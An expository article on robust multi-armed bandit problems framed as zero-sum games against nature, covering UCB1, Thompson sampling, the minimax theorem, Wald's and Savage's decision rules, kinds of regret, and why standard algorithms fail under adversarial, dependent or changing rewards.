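# Robust multi-armed bandits as games against nature

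## What is a robust bandit problem?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options, called arms, that pay uncertain rewards. The learner, who makes the choices, does not know at first what each arm pays and can find out only by trying it. In a *robust* bandit problem, the reward also depends on something outside the learner's control, such as the weather, the mix of patients arriving at a clinic, or a competitor's move. The literature calls all such factors "nature". The learner wants a way of choosing that performs acceptably even if nature's choices are the worst possible. This makes the problem a game between the learner and nature, even though nature need not be hostile or have any goals.

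### Arms, rounds and the need to explore

"One-armed bandit" is an old term for a slot machine. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, explain the name "multi-armed bandit" by describing a gambler at a machine with several levers. Each lever pays out at random from its own distribution, which the gambler doesn't know. In the formal problem, a learner pulls one of K arms in each of T rounds and sees only the reward from that arm, a restriction known as bandit feedback. The learner tries to collect as much reward as possible over all T rounds.

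The learner gets information about an arm only by pulling it, so in each round it must choose between exploiting, pulling the arm that has done best so far, and exploring, pulling an arm it knows less about in case that arm is better. Suppose the gambler has pulled arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, winning 600 and 400 times, and has pulled arm 3 only five times, winning twice. A greedy gambler will keep pulling arm 1 because it has the best record, although five pulls are far too few to rule out that arm 3 is better. A common fix is to pull a random arm every so often, but this tries arm 2 as often as arm 3, even though arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1.

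The classical version of the problem is the stochastic bandit, in which each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Two algorithms for it come up often.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". It applies to rewards between 0 and 1. The learner pulls every arm once, and from then on gives each arm a score,

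average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. The arm with the highest score gets the next pull. The second term is a bonus for ignorance, and its size comes from a standard probability bound: for any given number of pulls, the chance that an arm's true mean lies above its score is at most 1/t⁴. In the gambler's case the scores are about 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so arm 3 goes next. (A score above 1 is impossible as a mean; it just says that five pulls leave everything open.) The bonus shrinks as the pulls add up. If an arm's mean falls short of the best by Δ, the learner pulls it at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times on average, plus a small constant, so the total loss from pulling inferior arms grows only with the logarithm of T. UCB1 involves no randomness of its own. The same history always leads to the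 same arm, apart from ties.

Thompson sampling is much older. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments. The learner keeps a posterior, meaning a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given everything seen so far. In each round it draws one complete model of the arms from the posterior, pulls the arm that would be best if that model were true, and updates the posterior on the result. When each pull either wins or loses, the learner can describe its uncertainty about each arm's winning probability with a beta distribution, whose two parameters both start at 1 if every probability seems equally likely. A win adds one to the first parameter and a loss adds one to the second. Arm 3, with two wins and three losses, has the parameters 3 and 4. This distribution is very spread out, so a draw from it will sometimes be higher than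 the draw for arm 1. Russo and colleagues give the resulting chances of pulling arms 1, 2 and 3 as roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Those are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best one, so the learner rarely explores arms that are unlikely to be the best.

Both methods try to estimate an arm's true mean, so both assume that it has one. Auer and colleagues point out that UCB1 does not need strictly independent rewards, because their bound still holds as long as an arm's expected reward, given its past rewards, is the same in every round. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) observed that earlier solutions had almost always relied on statistical assumptions about the machines. If nature influences the rewards, those assumptions may be false, and a theory that does without them needs a different basis.

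### Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum matrix game, the learner picks one of K rows and nature simultaneously picks one of M columns. If they pick row i and column j, the learner receives the entry A_ij and nature loses the same amount, so the learner wants A_ij to be large and nature wants it to be small. The following game, with two arms and two actions for nature, is the running example.

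| | Nature plays 1 | Nature plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm 1** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Arm 2** | 0 | 1/3 |

A learner whose choices nature can predict cannot guarantee earning more than 0. Arm 1 has a prize twice as big as arm 2's, but a learner who always plays it earns nothing if nature always plays 2. Likewise, a learner who always plays arm 2 earns nothing if nature always plays 1. Alternating between the arms also earns nothing if nature has noticed the pattern.

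The solution is to randomize with carefully chosen probabilities. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions, from which the player draws an action. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes von Neumann's 1928 formulation, in which the player fixes the probabilities and then draws a number from an urn filled to match them. Nature may know the probabilities but does not see the draw.

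Let the learner play arm 1 with probability p and arm 2 with probability 1 − p. If nature plays 1, the expected reward is 2p/3. If nature plays 2, it is (1 − p)/3. The learner can count only on the smaller of the two. Tossing a fair coin (p = 1/2) gives 1/3 and 1/6, so it guarantees 1/6, which is already better than nothing. As p rises the first quantity grows and the second shrinks, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal:

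2p/3 = (1 − p)/3, which gives p = 1/3 and an expected reward of 2/9.

So the learner should play arm 1 a third of the time and arm 2 two thirds of the time, and will then earn 2/9 per round on average whatever nature does. The learner plays arm 2 more often, even though its prize is smaller, because nature has more to gain by avoiding the big prize. Arm 2 has to be played just often enough that nature no longer gains anything by doing so.

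If nature plays 1 with probability q, arm 1 earns the learner 2q/3 and arm 2 earns (1 − q)/3. Nature chooses q to make the larger of these as small as possible, and the same algebra gives q = 1/3 and, again, a value of 2/9. So the learner can secure 2/9, and nature can stop the learner from getting more. If neither side could randomize, the learner could secure only 0, and nature could hold the learner only to 1/3.

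That the gap closes is no accident of these numbers. Write x for the learner's mixed strategy, y for nature's, and xᵀAy for the expected reward, which is the sum of x_i A_ij y_j over all rows and columns. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in every finite game of this kind

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

Both sides of the equation equal the *game value*, v. On the left, the learner commits to a distribution first and nature responds; on the right, nature commits first. The left side is at most the right, because responding is never worse than committing. It is harder to prove that the left side is also at least the right. Émile Borel, who had studied such games before von Neumann, could not prove this and even doubted it was true, according to Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*.

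*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) takes a modern route to the theorem, through linear programming. The learner looks for the largest number g, and probabilities x, such that the expected reward is at least g against every column. Nature looks for the smallest upper limit on the expected reward that it can enforce against every row. These two optimisation problems are duals, so their optimal values are equal by a basic theorem of linear programming. Linear programming also gives a practical way to compute v and the learner's best mixed strategy in games too large to solve by hand.

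Forgó models the penalty kick in football as a three-by-three game, with invented but plausible scoring rates. A kicker who always shoots to the same side can count on only five goals in ten attempts, because the keeper will dive that way. Choosing right, middle or left at random, with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.17 and 0.42, yields roughly 7.2 goals in ten wherever the keeper goes.

Kjeldsen notes that critics have called the minimax solution too defensive, since it settles only what a player can do in the worst case. In the running example, the one-third, two-thirds mixture earns 2/9 whatever nature does, even if nature is not adversarial. Always playing arm 1 would earn 1/3 if nature tossed a fair coin each round, and 2/3 if nature always played 1. The mixture gives up these higher payoffs in exchange for a guaranteed 2/9. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the learner knows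 about nature, and a learner with solid grounds for expecting the fair coin would be foolish to use the mixture.

### The game with unknown entries

A robust bandit is a matrix game of this kind, played over and over by a learner who does not know the numbers in the matrix. In round t the learner pulls arm i, nature picks outcome j, and the reward is A_ij plus some random noise that averages out to zero. A learner who knew A would solve the linear program once and draw from the same mixed strategy forever. A learner who does not know A has to explore, as in any bandit problem, with one awkward difference: it controls only the row. If nature never plays 2, no amount of effort will reveal that arm 2 can pay 1/3. (With a single column nature has no choices to make, and the stochastic bandit comes back as a special case.)

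In the robust bandit problem, as O'Donoghue and colleagues define it, nature's choices may be *non-stationary*, meaning that their probabilities change over time, as when ice on the roads becomes more common in December. They may also be *dependent across time*, meaning that the outcome in one round depends on earlier rounds, as when a road that floods on Monday is likely to be flooded on Tuesday too. The learner therefore needs a policy that is good in the minimax sense, against every sequence that nature might produce.

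One of their examples is a clinical trial in which a characteristic of the patients is discovered only after treatment. The treatments are the arms, and the characteristic is nature's action. In the running example, suppose that treatment 1 cures two thirds of the patients with trait 1 and nobody else, while treatment 2 cures one third of the patients with trait 2 and nobody else. In the first year, two thirds of the patients have trait 1, so treatment 1 cures 4/9 of those who get it and treatment 2 cures only 1/9. The doctors would settle on treatment 1. In the second year, the trial opens another site, the share of patients with trait 1 falls to a tenth, and the cure rates become 1/15 and 3/10. A trial that assigned the treatments at random with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 would have an expected cure rate of 2/9 in both years, which is worse than treatment 1 in the first year but much better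 in the second.

Clinical trials are the oldest motivation for bandits, but researchers have been slow to use bandits in practice. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) describes bandits as ideal models for trials and reports that clinical researchers strongly disagreed. *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2013) gives a major reason for this reluctance. Assigning more patients to the treatment that seems better helps more of them during the trial, but it can greatly reduce the trial's power to detect that one treatment really is better. A robust policy changes what the learner is protected against, but does not by itself remove this conflict.

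Choosing a route to work is a more everyday example. Russo and colleagues treat it as a stochastic problem, in which every stretch of road has a fixed average travel time and each day's delay is drawn independently around it. In the robust version, the average times are still unknown, but they also depend on the traffic or the state of the roads. The commuter has to pick a route without knowing that day's conditions, and a motorway that is fastest when clear may be very slow in heavy traffic. The same structure appears when deciding where to place a server so that requests from unpredictable locations do not wait too long.

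In all of these, "nature" stands for circumstances, and assuming the worst case is a precaution. Sometimes, though, the opponent is real. O'Donoghue and colleagues mention online advertising, where the clicks that a standard bandit algorithm learns from may come from bots run by fraudsters, who have an incentive to respond to what the advertiser does.

The examples also differ in what the learner finds out afterwards. Once a trial has recorded a patient's trait, the doctors know both the row and the column, so they can assign the result to the right entry of the matrix. A commuter who only checks the clock on arrival may know that the trip took fifty minutes, but not whether an accident, the rain or the route itself was the cause.

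## How is it written as a game against nature?

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the "game against nature" in 1945. He observed that a researcher who must act on limited data is much like a player in one of von Neumann's zero-sum games. The researcher's loss depends on both the researcher's decision and the true state of the world, which nature has chosen and the researcher does not know. Wald's 1950 book, quoted in Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), suggests that a researcher ignorant of nature's choice might reasonably "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk", though Wald did not suppose that nature really wishes anyone harm.

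To write a bandit problem as a game against nature, we must decide what nature controls, how much it knows when it acts, what the learner sees afterwards, and what total reward counts as good. These choices can change the value of the game. In the running example, one change to what nature knows lowers the value from 2/9 to 0.

### What nature controls and what it knows

In a matrix game, nature picks a column, which determines the reward each arm would give in that round. Nature can only choose among the matrix's columns. In the running example, neither column is all zeros, so at least one arm always gives a positive reward, which is why the learner can guarantee a positive reward.

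In other versions, nature may set each arm's reward to any value, without using a matrix, or pick an arm's reward distribution from a set that the learner considers possible. In a robust Markov decision process, where actions also move the learner between states, nature picks the probabilities of those moves. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also analyses that problem as a two-player game.

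The weakest kind of nature is *oblivious*, meaning that it fixes its whole sequence of choices before the first round. The weather is like this if nothing the learner does can affect it. An *adaptive* nature may use the history of play. One reason to allow this, which Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, is that when hidden variables influence an environment, its behaviour looks history-dependent to anyone who cannot see them. For example, a shortcut may fill up because the neighbours have followed the commuter onto it. They also warn against giving nature too much power, since the learner then prepares for worst cases that could never happen. If nature instead had to draw its column from one fixed distribution in every round, each arm would have a constant mean and the problem would be a stochastic bandit again.

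Nature may also know the learner's mixed strategy for the current round. The learner computes its probabilities from what it has seen, so an opponent who knows the algorithm and has seen the same history could compute them anyway. Knowing the strategy also doesn't reduce what a learner who knows the matrix can guarantee, because the game value is already defined with the learner committing to its probabilities first and then facing the worst column.

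Seeing the arm that the learner has drawn is another matter. For a learner with mixed strategy x, the two guarantees are

nature sees only x: min over j of (Σ_i x_i A_ij)

nature sees the drawn arm: Σ_i x_i (min over j of A_ij).

On the second line, nature picks the worst column for each arm separately. The result is a weighted average of the row minima, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so the learner gains nothing by mixing and can always play the arm with the largest minimum. Both rows of the running example contain a 0, so the game is now worth 0 instead of 2/9. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, call the largest row minimum the pure-strategy maximin value, because it is the most a learner can guarantee without randomising.

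The same distinction appears in robust control. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) calls an adversary "current-action-aware" if it can respond to the action just taken and "current-action-unaware" if it cannot. In decision processes, Wang and colleagues distinguish a nature that may choose separately for each action from one that must make a single choice for all the actions in a state. Grand-Clément connects separate choices with games in which the players take turns and see each other's moves, and a single choice with games in which they move at the same time.

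The right version depends on the application. In the clinical trial, the patient's trait exists before the doctors draw a treatment, so nature cannot react to the draw. But a click-fraud bot that loads a web page can see which advertisement is on it before clicking, so a model in which the bot cannot see the draw would be too optimistic.

### The repeated matrix game

The usual formulation of the robust bandit hides the draw from nature and hides nothing else. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, gives a clean statement of it. The payoff matrix A has entries between −1 and 1, stays fixed throughout, and is unknown to the learner. Each round t then has four steps:

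1. The learner chooses a mixed strategy x_t, using only what it has seen so far.
2. Nature chooses a mixed strategy y_t. It may use the matrix A, the history and x_t.
3. The learner draws an arm i from x_t, and nature independently draws a column j from y_t.
4. The learner receives a noisy reward whose expected value is A_ij. It sees the reward and nature's column j.

So nature knows from the start what the learner has to find out. Given both mixed strategies, the learner's expected reward in the round is x_tᵀAy_t.

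Papers differ in how they model the noise and in what the learner sees. O'Donoghue and colleagues take the noise to be independent from round to round, with a known distribution, while Zhang lets it depend on the history as long as it averages to zero. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) instead uses a random matrix with average A in each round. The learner sees the whole matrix under full information, and only the entry selected by the two players' actions under bandit feedback. Ito and colleagues call a learner *informed* if it sees nature's action as well as the reward, and *uninformed* if it sees only the reward. Maiti and colleagues give ride-sharing as an example where the action is hidden, since a firm may see how its competitor's decisions turned out without knowing how the competitor matched riders to drivers.

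*Adaptive Decision Processes* (Rosenfeld, 1962), a report based on an MIT thesis, describes an early version of this game. Two players repeat a zero-sum game in which some entries of the payoff matrix stay hidden until the players' choices first lead to them. In Rosenfeld's example, a country is under attack from armed missiles and decoys that look the same in flight. The defender loses 2 units by shooting down a decoy. It loses either 1 or 4 units by letting an armed missile land, and its two spies disagree about which. It loses nothing by shooting down an armed missile or letting a decoy land.

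If the true figure is 1, the defender's minimax strategy is to shoot at a third of the missiles, and the game is worth −2/3 per missile. If it is 4, the defender should shoot at two thirds of them, and the game is worth −4/3. The defender can learn which figure is true only by letting an armed missile land, and the attacker decides when to send one. One landing reveals the figure exactly, so the game has no noise, but it already has the central difficulty of the robust bandit.

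### Three kinds of regret

Rosenfeld also saw why long-run average reward is a poor way to score a learner. If two learners both uncover every hidden entry within a thousand rounds and play perfectly from then on, their averages converge to the same number, even if one lost far more reward than the other while learning. Rosenfeld instead summed the difference between the value of the fully known game and the expected reward over all rounds, a total now called the Nash-value regret.

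Other kinds of regret use other benchmarks. Let G be the learner's total reward over T rounds. Let G_i be the total that arm i would have earned, noise aside, against the columns that nature actually played, and let B be the total from playing the best arm of every separate round. With E for expected value,

Nash-value regret = T·v − E[G]

external regret = (the largest E[G_i] over all arms i) − E[G]

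dynamic regret = E[B] − E[G].

External and dynamic regret both hold nature's columns fixed, although an adaptive nature might have chosen different columns if the player had chosen a different arm. Policy regret accounts for that reaction. Rosenfeld contrasted the per-round loss, v minus the expected reward, with a measure from the statistician Leonard Savage, who compared a player's reward with what the player could have received by knowing the opponent's choice. Dynamic regret is the sum of Savage's measure over all rounds.

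Nash-value regret is never larger than external regret, and the proof is short. Let x* be a minimax mixed strategy for A. It earns at least v on average against every column, so whatever columns nature played,

T·v ≤ Σ_i x*_i G_i.

Taking expected values on both sides turns the right-hand side into a weighted average of the numbers E[G_i], which is at most the largest of them. Subtracting E[G] from both sides gives the result. External regret is never larger than dynamic regret, because the best arm of each round gives at least as much reward in that round as any fixed arm. Maiti and colleagues pick the best arm separately for each possible course of play and then average. This can only increase external regret, so Nash-value regret is still the smaller one. Ito and colleagues add an even weaker standard, which replaces v with the pure-strategy maximin value. In the running example that benchmark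 is 0, and every learner meets it because no entry is negative.

The three kinds of regret can differ widely. Suppose that nature alternates between its two actions for 900 rounds of the running example, while the learner plays arm 1 with probability 1/3 in each round. The learner's expected total reward is 200, which equals 900 times the game's value of 2/9, so its Nash-value regret is 0. Always playing arm 1 would have earned 300, so the external regret is 100. Playing the better arm in every round would have earned 450, so the dynamic regret is 250.

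Dynamic regret is too demanding a target if nature's moves are unrestricted. Suppose nature plays 1 with probability 1/3, independently in each round. Both arms then pay 2/9 on average, so every learner expects 200 over 900 rounds, even one who knows the whole matrix. Someone who saw each column in advance would expect 400. Every learner therefore has an expected dynamic regret of 200, or 2/9 per round, which learning cannot reduce.

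### Two rules called "minimax"

The word "minimax" covers two different rules. The first maximises the smallest expected reward and is usually attributed to Wald. The second minimises the largest regret and is usually attributed to Savage, who reviewed Wald's book in 1951. According to Giocoli, however, Savage presented the second rule as Wald's own principle. Savage defined the loss from an act, in a given state of the world, as the most that any act could have earned in that state minus what this act earned, and the rule minimises the largest such loss. He complained that Wald had failed to distinguish this rule from minimising the largest *negative income*, which is the same as maximising the smallest reward. Savage wrote of that version that "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested".

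In one round of the running example, the two rules lead to opposite choices. The first rule uses the minimax mixture, which plays arm 1 with probability 1/3 and guarantees 2/9. The second rule uses the regrets, which we get by subtracting each entry from the largest entry in its column.

| Regret | Nature plays 1 | Nature plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm 1** | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Arm 2** | 2/3 | 0 |

If the learner plays arm 1 with probability p, its expected regret is 2(1 − p)/3 when nature plays 1 and p/3 when nature plays 2. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

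2(1 − p)/3 = p/3, which gives p = 2/3 and an expected regret of 2/9.

A learner who follows the first rule plays arm 1 a third of the time (p = 1/3), because nature can withhold the big prize. This guarantees an expected reward of 2/9, but the regret can be as high as 4/9. A learner who follows the second rule plays arm 1 two thirds of the time (p = 2/3), because missing the big prize causes more regret than playing arm 1 when the prize is withheld. The regret then never exceeds 2/9, but the guaranteed expected reward is only 1/9.

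Both rules have awkward consequences. Savage objected that maximising the smallest reward can make evidence useless, so that no amount of experimentation changes what the decision-maker does. This happens if nature has a third action under which neither arm gives any reward, as with a patient whom neither treatment can help. The value of the game drops to 0, every mixed strategy is equally good in the worst case, and the learner has no reason to learn anything. Nash-value regret has the same problem because its benchmark is also 0. Minimising the largest regret still gives p = 2/3, since both arms do equally well in the new column.

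Regret, however, depends on which arms are available. Suppose the original two columns gain a third arm, with reward −2 if nature plays 1 and reward 1 if nature plays 2. The best reward in the second column rises from 1/3 to 1, so the regrets of arm 1 are now 0 and 1, those of arm 2 are 2/3 and 2/3, and those of arm 3 are 8/3 and 0. To minimise the largest regret, the learner should now always play arm 2. (If nature plays 1 with probability 0.3, the three arms have expected regrets of 0.7, 0.67 and 0.8, so no mixture can beat arm 2.) Adding the third arm therefore stops the learner from playing arm 1, even though the learner never plays the third arm. Maximising the smallest reward gives p = 1/3 with or without the third arm.

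Critics called it paradoxical that a new option could change the rule's recommendation without being chosen itself. According to Giocoli, Savage replied that the rule suits a group whose members hold different beliefs about the world. If some members favour the new option, the fair compromise may shift even though the group does not choose that option. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) used axioms to study the competing decision criteria.

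Robust bandits combine the rule attributed to Wald with Savage's rule. O'Donoghue and colleagues judge an algorithm by its largest Nash-value regret over a family of possible matrices. Nash-value regret measures the learner against v, the best worst-case reward, so they treat nature's columns according to Wald's rule. They treat the unknown matrix according to Savage's, because they compare the learner with someone who knew A from the start. They also consider a Bayesian alternative, which averages the regret over a prior on matrices instead of taking the maximum.

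### Would an opponent try to cause regret?

Maiti and colleagues argue that external regret misrepresents the incentives of the two players. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a game value of 0. The learner knows the rules. The opponent plays rock about a third of the time, paper about two thirds, and scissors never. If these fractions were exact, paper and scissors would each earn the learner an average of 1/3 of a point per round. The opponent shifts them by 1/(16√T) one way or the other, which makes either paper or scissors slightly better. The learner can't reliably tell which in T rounds, so for at least one of the two shifts it falls short of the best fixed move by at least √T/128.

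The opponent causes the learner some external regret, but loses heavily in doing so. The best fixed move wins at least T/3, so any learner whose external regret is at most T/10 wins at least 7T/30. Over a million rounds, the opponent loses more than 233,000 points to be sure of causing about 8 points of regret. An opponent that cared about its own score would not do this. Maiti and colleagues add that the best fixed arm in hindsight changes when the opponent adapts, whereas the game value is fixed.

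The example shows that an opponent can give up an amount proportional to T to inflict external regret of order √T, but not that it must. An opponent who plays all three moves almost equally, with a tilt of order 1/√T, also forces external regret of order √T and gives up only an amount of order √T.

A good argument for external regret is that it rewards a learner for exploiting a weak opponent. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors never plays rock. A learner that plays rock a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time then wins an average of 1/3 of a point per round, whether the opponent plays paper or scissors. A learner that plays each move equally often wins nothing on average. Its Nash-value regret is 0, but its external regret is at least T/3 over T rounds.

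This reply is especially strong when the opponent really is nature. The incentive argument applies to a rival trying to protect its own score. Road conditions and the mix of patients at a clinic have no score to protect, and they may well be easy to exploit for months at a time. Low external regret implies low Nash-value regret, so external regret is the better target when it can be kept low. The argument for using the weaker standard, Nash-value regret, is that a learner who sees nature's actions can sometimes get it far below √T. Maiti and colleagues prove that this is impossible for external regret, even in two-by-two games.

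The main formulations compare as follows.

| What nature chooses | What nature may know | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A column of a fixed, unknown matrix (O'Donoghue and colleagues; Maiti and colleagues; Zhang) | The matrix, the history and the learner's mixed strategy | The game value in every round (Nash-value regret) |
| A column of a fixed, unknown matrix (Ito and colleagues) | The history | The largest row minimum in every round |
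| Any list of rewards, one for each arm | Nothing, or the history | The best single arm (external regret) or the best arm of every round (dynamic regret) |
| Transition probabilities (Wang and colleagues; Grand-Clément) | The current state, and in some versions the history or the action | The largest total reward that a policy can guarantee |

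## Why do standard bandit algorithms fail?

O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute the failure of standard algorithms to two features of nature's choices, dependence across time and non-stationarity. A more basic problem is that UCB1 is predictable, and an opponent who can predict the learner's next pull can do more damage than dependence or non-stationarity alone.

### Predictable choices

UCB1 is deterministic, so anyone who knows the algorithm and the history can compute the next pull. Suppose that in the running example, nature uses this to play 2 whenever arm 1 is next and 1 whenever arm 2 is next, so every pull pays 0. Both averages stay at 0 and the scores differ only in their bonuses, so UCB1 always pulls the arm it has pulled less often. It alternates between the arms for 1,000 rounds and earns nothing, while the minimax mixture would earn about 222. Always playing arm 1 against the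 same columns would have earned 333, because arm 1 would have paid 2/3 in each of the 500 rounds in which UCB1 pulled arm 2.

If the rewards carry no noise and UCB1 breaks ties in favour of arm 1, even an oblivious nature can make it choose the wrong arm in every round, by fixing the sequence 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on in advance. Patients with the two traits could happen to arrive at a clinic in this alternating order, and UCB1 would then give every patient the wrong treatment. Recording the traits wouldn't help, since UCB1 keeps one average per arm and doesn't use the traits.

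A better formula for the scores wouldn't help either, because *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári) gives a construction that defeats every deterministic policy. Suppose there are two arms with rewards between 0 and 1. An adversary who knows the policy can predict its first pull, and gives that arm a reward of 0 and the other arm a reward of 1. The learner sees a 0, which determines its second pull, so the adversary can set the rewards the same way in every round. After T rounds the learner has earned nothing, while the rewards of the two arms add up to T. At least one arm therefore has a total reward of at least T/2, so the external regret is at least T/2. With K arms, the adversary gives a reward of 1 to each of the K − 1 arms the learner doesn't pull, and the bound becomes T(1 − 1/K).

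The deterministic policy also fails under Nash-value regret, the weaker standard. The construction is a matrix game in which nature names an arm and the learner receives 1 unless it pulled that arm. A learner who picks uniformly at random expects 1 − 1/K per round whatever nature does, and this is the value of the game. The deterministic policy earns 0, so its Nash-value regret is also T(1 − 1/K).

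The learner therefore has to draw its arm at random, although it may compute the probabilities deterministically. Thompson sampling draws at random, but only because the learner is unsure which arm is best. As the learner becomes surer, its draws become more predictable, and nothing in the algorithm moves the probabilities towards the minimax mixture. This kind of randomness is not enough. In experiments by O'Donoghue and colleagues, an opponent who knew the learner's probabilities exploited ordinary Thompson sampling as badly as they exploited ordinary UCB.

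### Rewards that depend on the past

The average of n independent rewards has a standard error proportional to 1/√n, because the individual errors tend to cancel. When successive rewards resemble each other, the errors cancel less. Let σ² be the variance of a single reward and suppose that rewards k rounds apart have correlation ρᵏ, the pattern called first-order autocorrelation. For large n, the variance of the average is about

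(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, the last factor is 19. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses the same factor to define an effective sample size, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), so 100 observations count as about 5. In the paper's simulations, each arm's loss has two levels and stays at its current level with probability (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.95 when ρ = 0.9. A spell at one level lasts 20 rounds on average, so 100 rounds contain only about five spells.

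For such rewards, UCB1's bonus is too small by a factor of √19, or about 4.4. If 19 observations are worth only one, the bound of 1/t⁴ on the chance that an arm's true mean lies above its score weakens to roughly 1/t^0.2, because the exponent also shrinks by a factor of about 19. After 1,000 rounds this is about one in four, where the original bound was one in a trillion. The proof of logarithmic regret by Auer and colleagues adds up these chances over all rounds and all possible numbers of pulls. The sum is finite with 1/t⁴, but with 1/t^0.2 it grows without limit. (The correlation fades between pulls that are far apart, so the problem is worst for an arm that the learner pulls many times in a row.)

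UCB1's confidence intervals don't require independent rewards, only that the expected reward given the past is constant. Let μ be that constant, and let X_s and X_t be two rewards, with s earlier than t. Once X_s is known, X_t − μ still averages to zero, so the product of the errors, (X_s − μ)(X_t − μ), also averages to zero. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, even if the rewards depend strongly on each other in other ways, and the factor of 19 never appears. Under the same condition, Azuma's inequality gives the same kind of guarantee as for independent draws. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that n of them add up to nμ + a or more is at most exp(−2a²/n).

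For example, suppose an arm alternates between calm and wild spells that each last for weeks. It always pays 1/2 during calm spells, and pays 0 or 1 on a coin toss during wild ones. A reward of exactly 1/2 today makes the same reward very likely tomorrow, so the rewards are far from independent. But the expected reward is 1/2 every day, and UCB1's intervals remain valid.

Standard bandit algorithms fail because the *conditional mean*, the expected reward given the history, changes over time. Autocorrelation is one example. If ρ = 0.9 and today's reward is 0.2 above average, the best linear forecast for tomorrow is 0.18 above average.

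Even then, learning may only slow down. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (Abélès, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) allows noise that is predictable in the short run, as long as forecasts made d rounds ahead approach zero as d grows. Its algorithm is a version of UCB for arms whose expected reward is a linear function of known features. It uses wider confidence sets and ignores the most recent rewards, because their noise is likely to persist into the current round and would distort the estimates. If the dependence fades exponentially with a time constant of τ rounds, the regret is still of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, but multiplied by about τ. For ρ = 0.9, τ is between 9 and 10.

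*SGD with Dependent Data* (2026) reports an equally encouraging result for ε-greedy, which usually pulls the arm that looks best and occasionally pulls a random one. With suitable estimates, this rule achieves statistically optimal regret in a linear problem even when both the noise and the information that the learner sees before choosing depend on the past. By contrast, *Learning with Incomplete Context* (2025) notes that the usual proof fails when the noise is autoregressive, meaning that each value is partly carried over from earlier ones. The known fixes depend on exactly how the past affects the rewards, so a method that works when the carry-over depends on the learner's action may not work when a hidden process drives the rewards.

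The result of Abélès and colleagues also relies on the noise being the same whichever arm the learner pulls, so the noise never changes which arm is best, whereas in a matrix game the best arm can depend on nature's column. Suppose that in the running example nature repeats its last column with probability 0.95. Right after column 1, arm 1 has an expected reward of 0.63 and arm 2 only 0.02. Right after column 2, arm 1 has 0.03 and arm 2 has 0.32. A learner who sees each column and then plays the arm with the higher expected reward earns 0.475 per round on average, while the best fixed arm earns 1/3. UCB1 can at best find that fixed arm. It would still earn more than the game value of 2/9, so in this example UCB1 misses the extra reward that dependence makes available, but the guarantee still holds.

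If the expected payoffs keep changing, correlation over time even helps, because it makes old observations informative. *Quick-Draw Bandits* (2025) tests this with simulated payoffs that drift over a very large set of arms. When the drift was so fast that one round carried no information about the next, no policy tested did better than choosing at random. When roughly the last ten rounds were still relevant, a policy built for changing payoffs clearly beat the others. An upper-confidence method often underestimated its uncertainty about the current payoffs and kept returning to arms at the edge of the range.

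### Means that change while the learner isn't looking

UCB1 gives every past reward the same weight, which is right when the arms' mean rewards never change. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes a tension between remembering and forgetting past rewards. Using more of them reduces the random error in an estimate, but older rewards bias the estimate if the mean has changed since.

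Suppose nature plays 1 for the first 500 rounds of the running example and 2 for the next 500, with no noise. In the first half, UCB1 pulls arm 1 about 482 times and arm 2 about 18 times. Arm 1's reward then drops to 0, but its average starts at 2/3 and falls slowly, because each new 0 is only one observation among hundreds. UCB1 therefore still pulls arm 1 in roughly 290 of the last 500 rounds. It earns about 70 in the second half, while the minimax mixture would earn 111 in expectation and arm 2 alone would earn 167. Over the whole run, UCB1 still earns far more than the mixture, about 390 to 222, because it did so well in the first half, but in a clinical trial those early gains would not help the patients treated in the second half.

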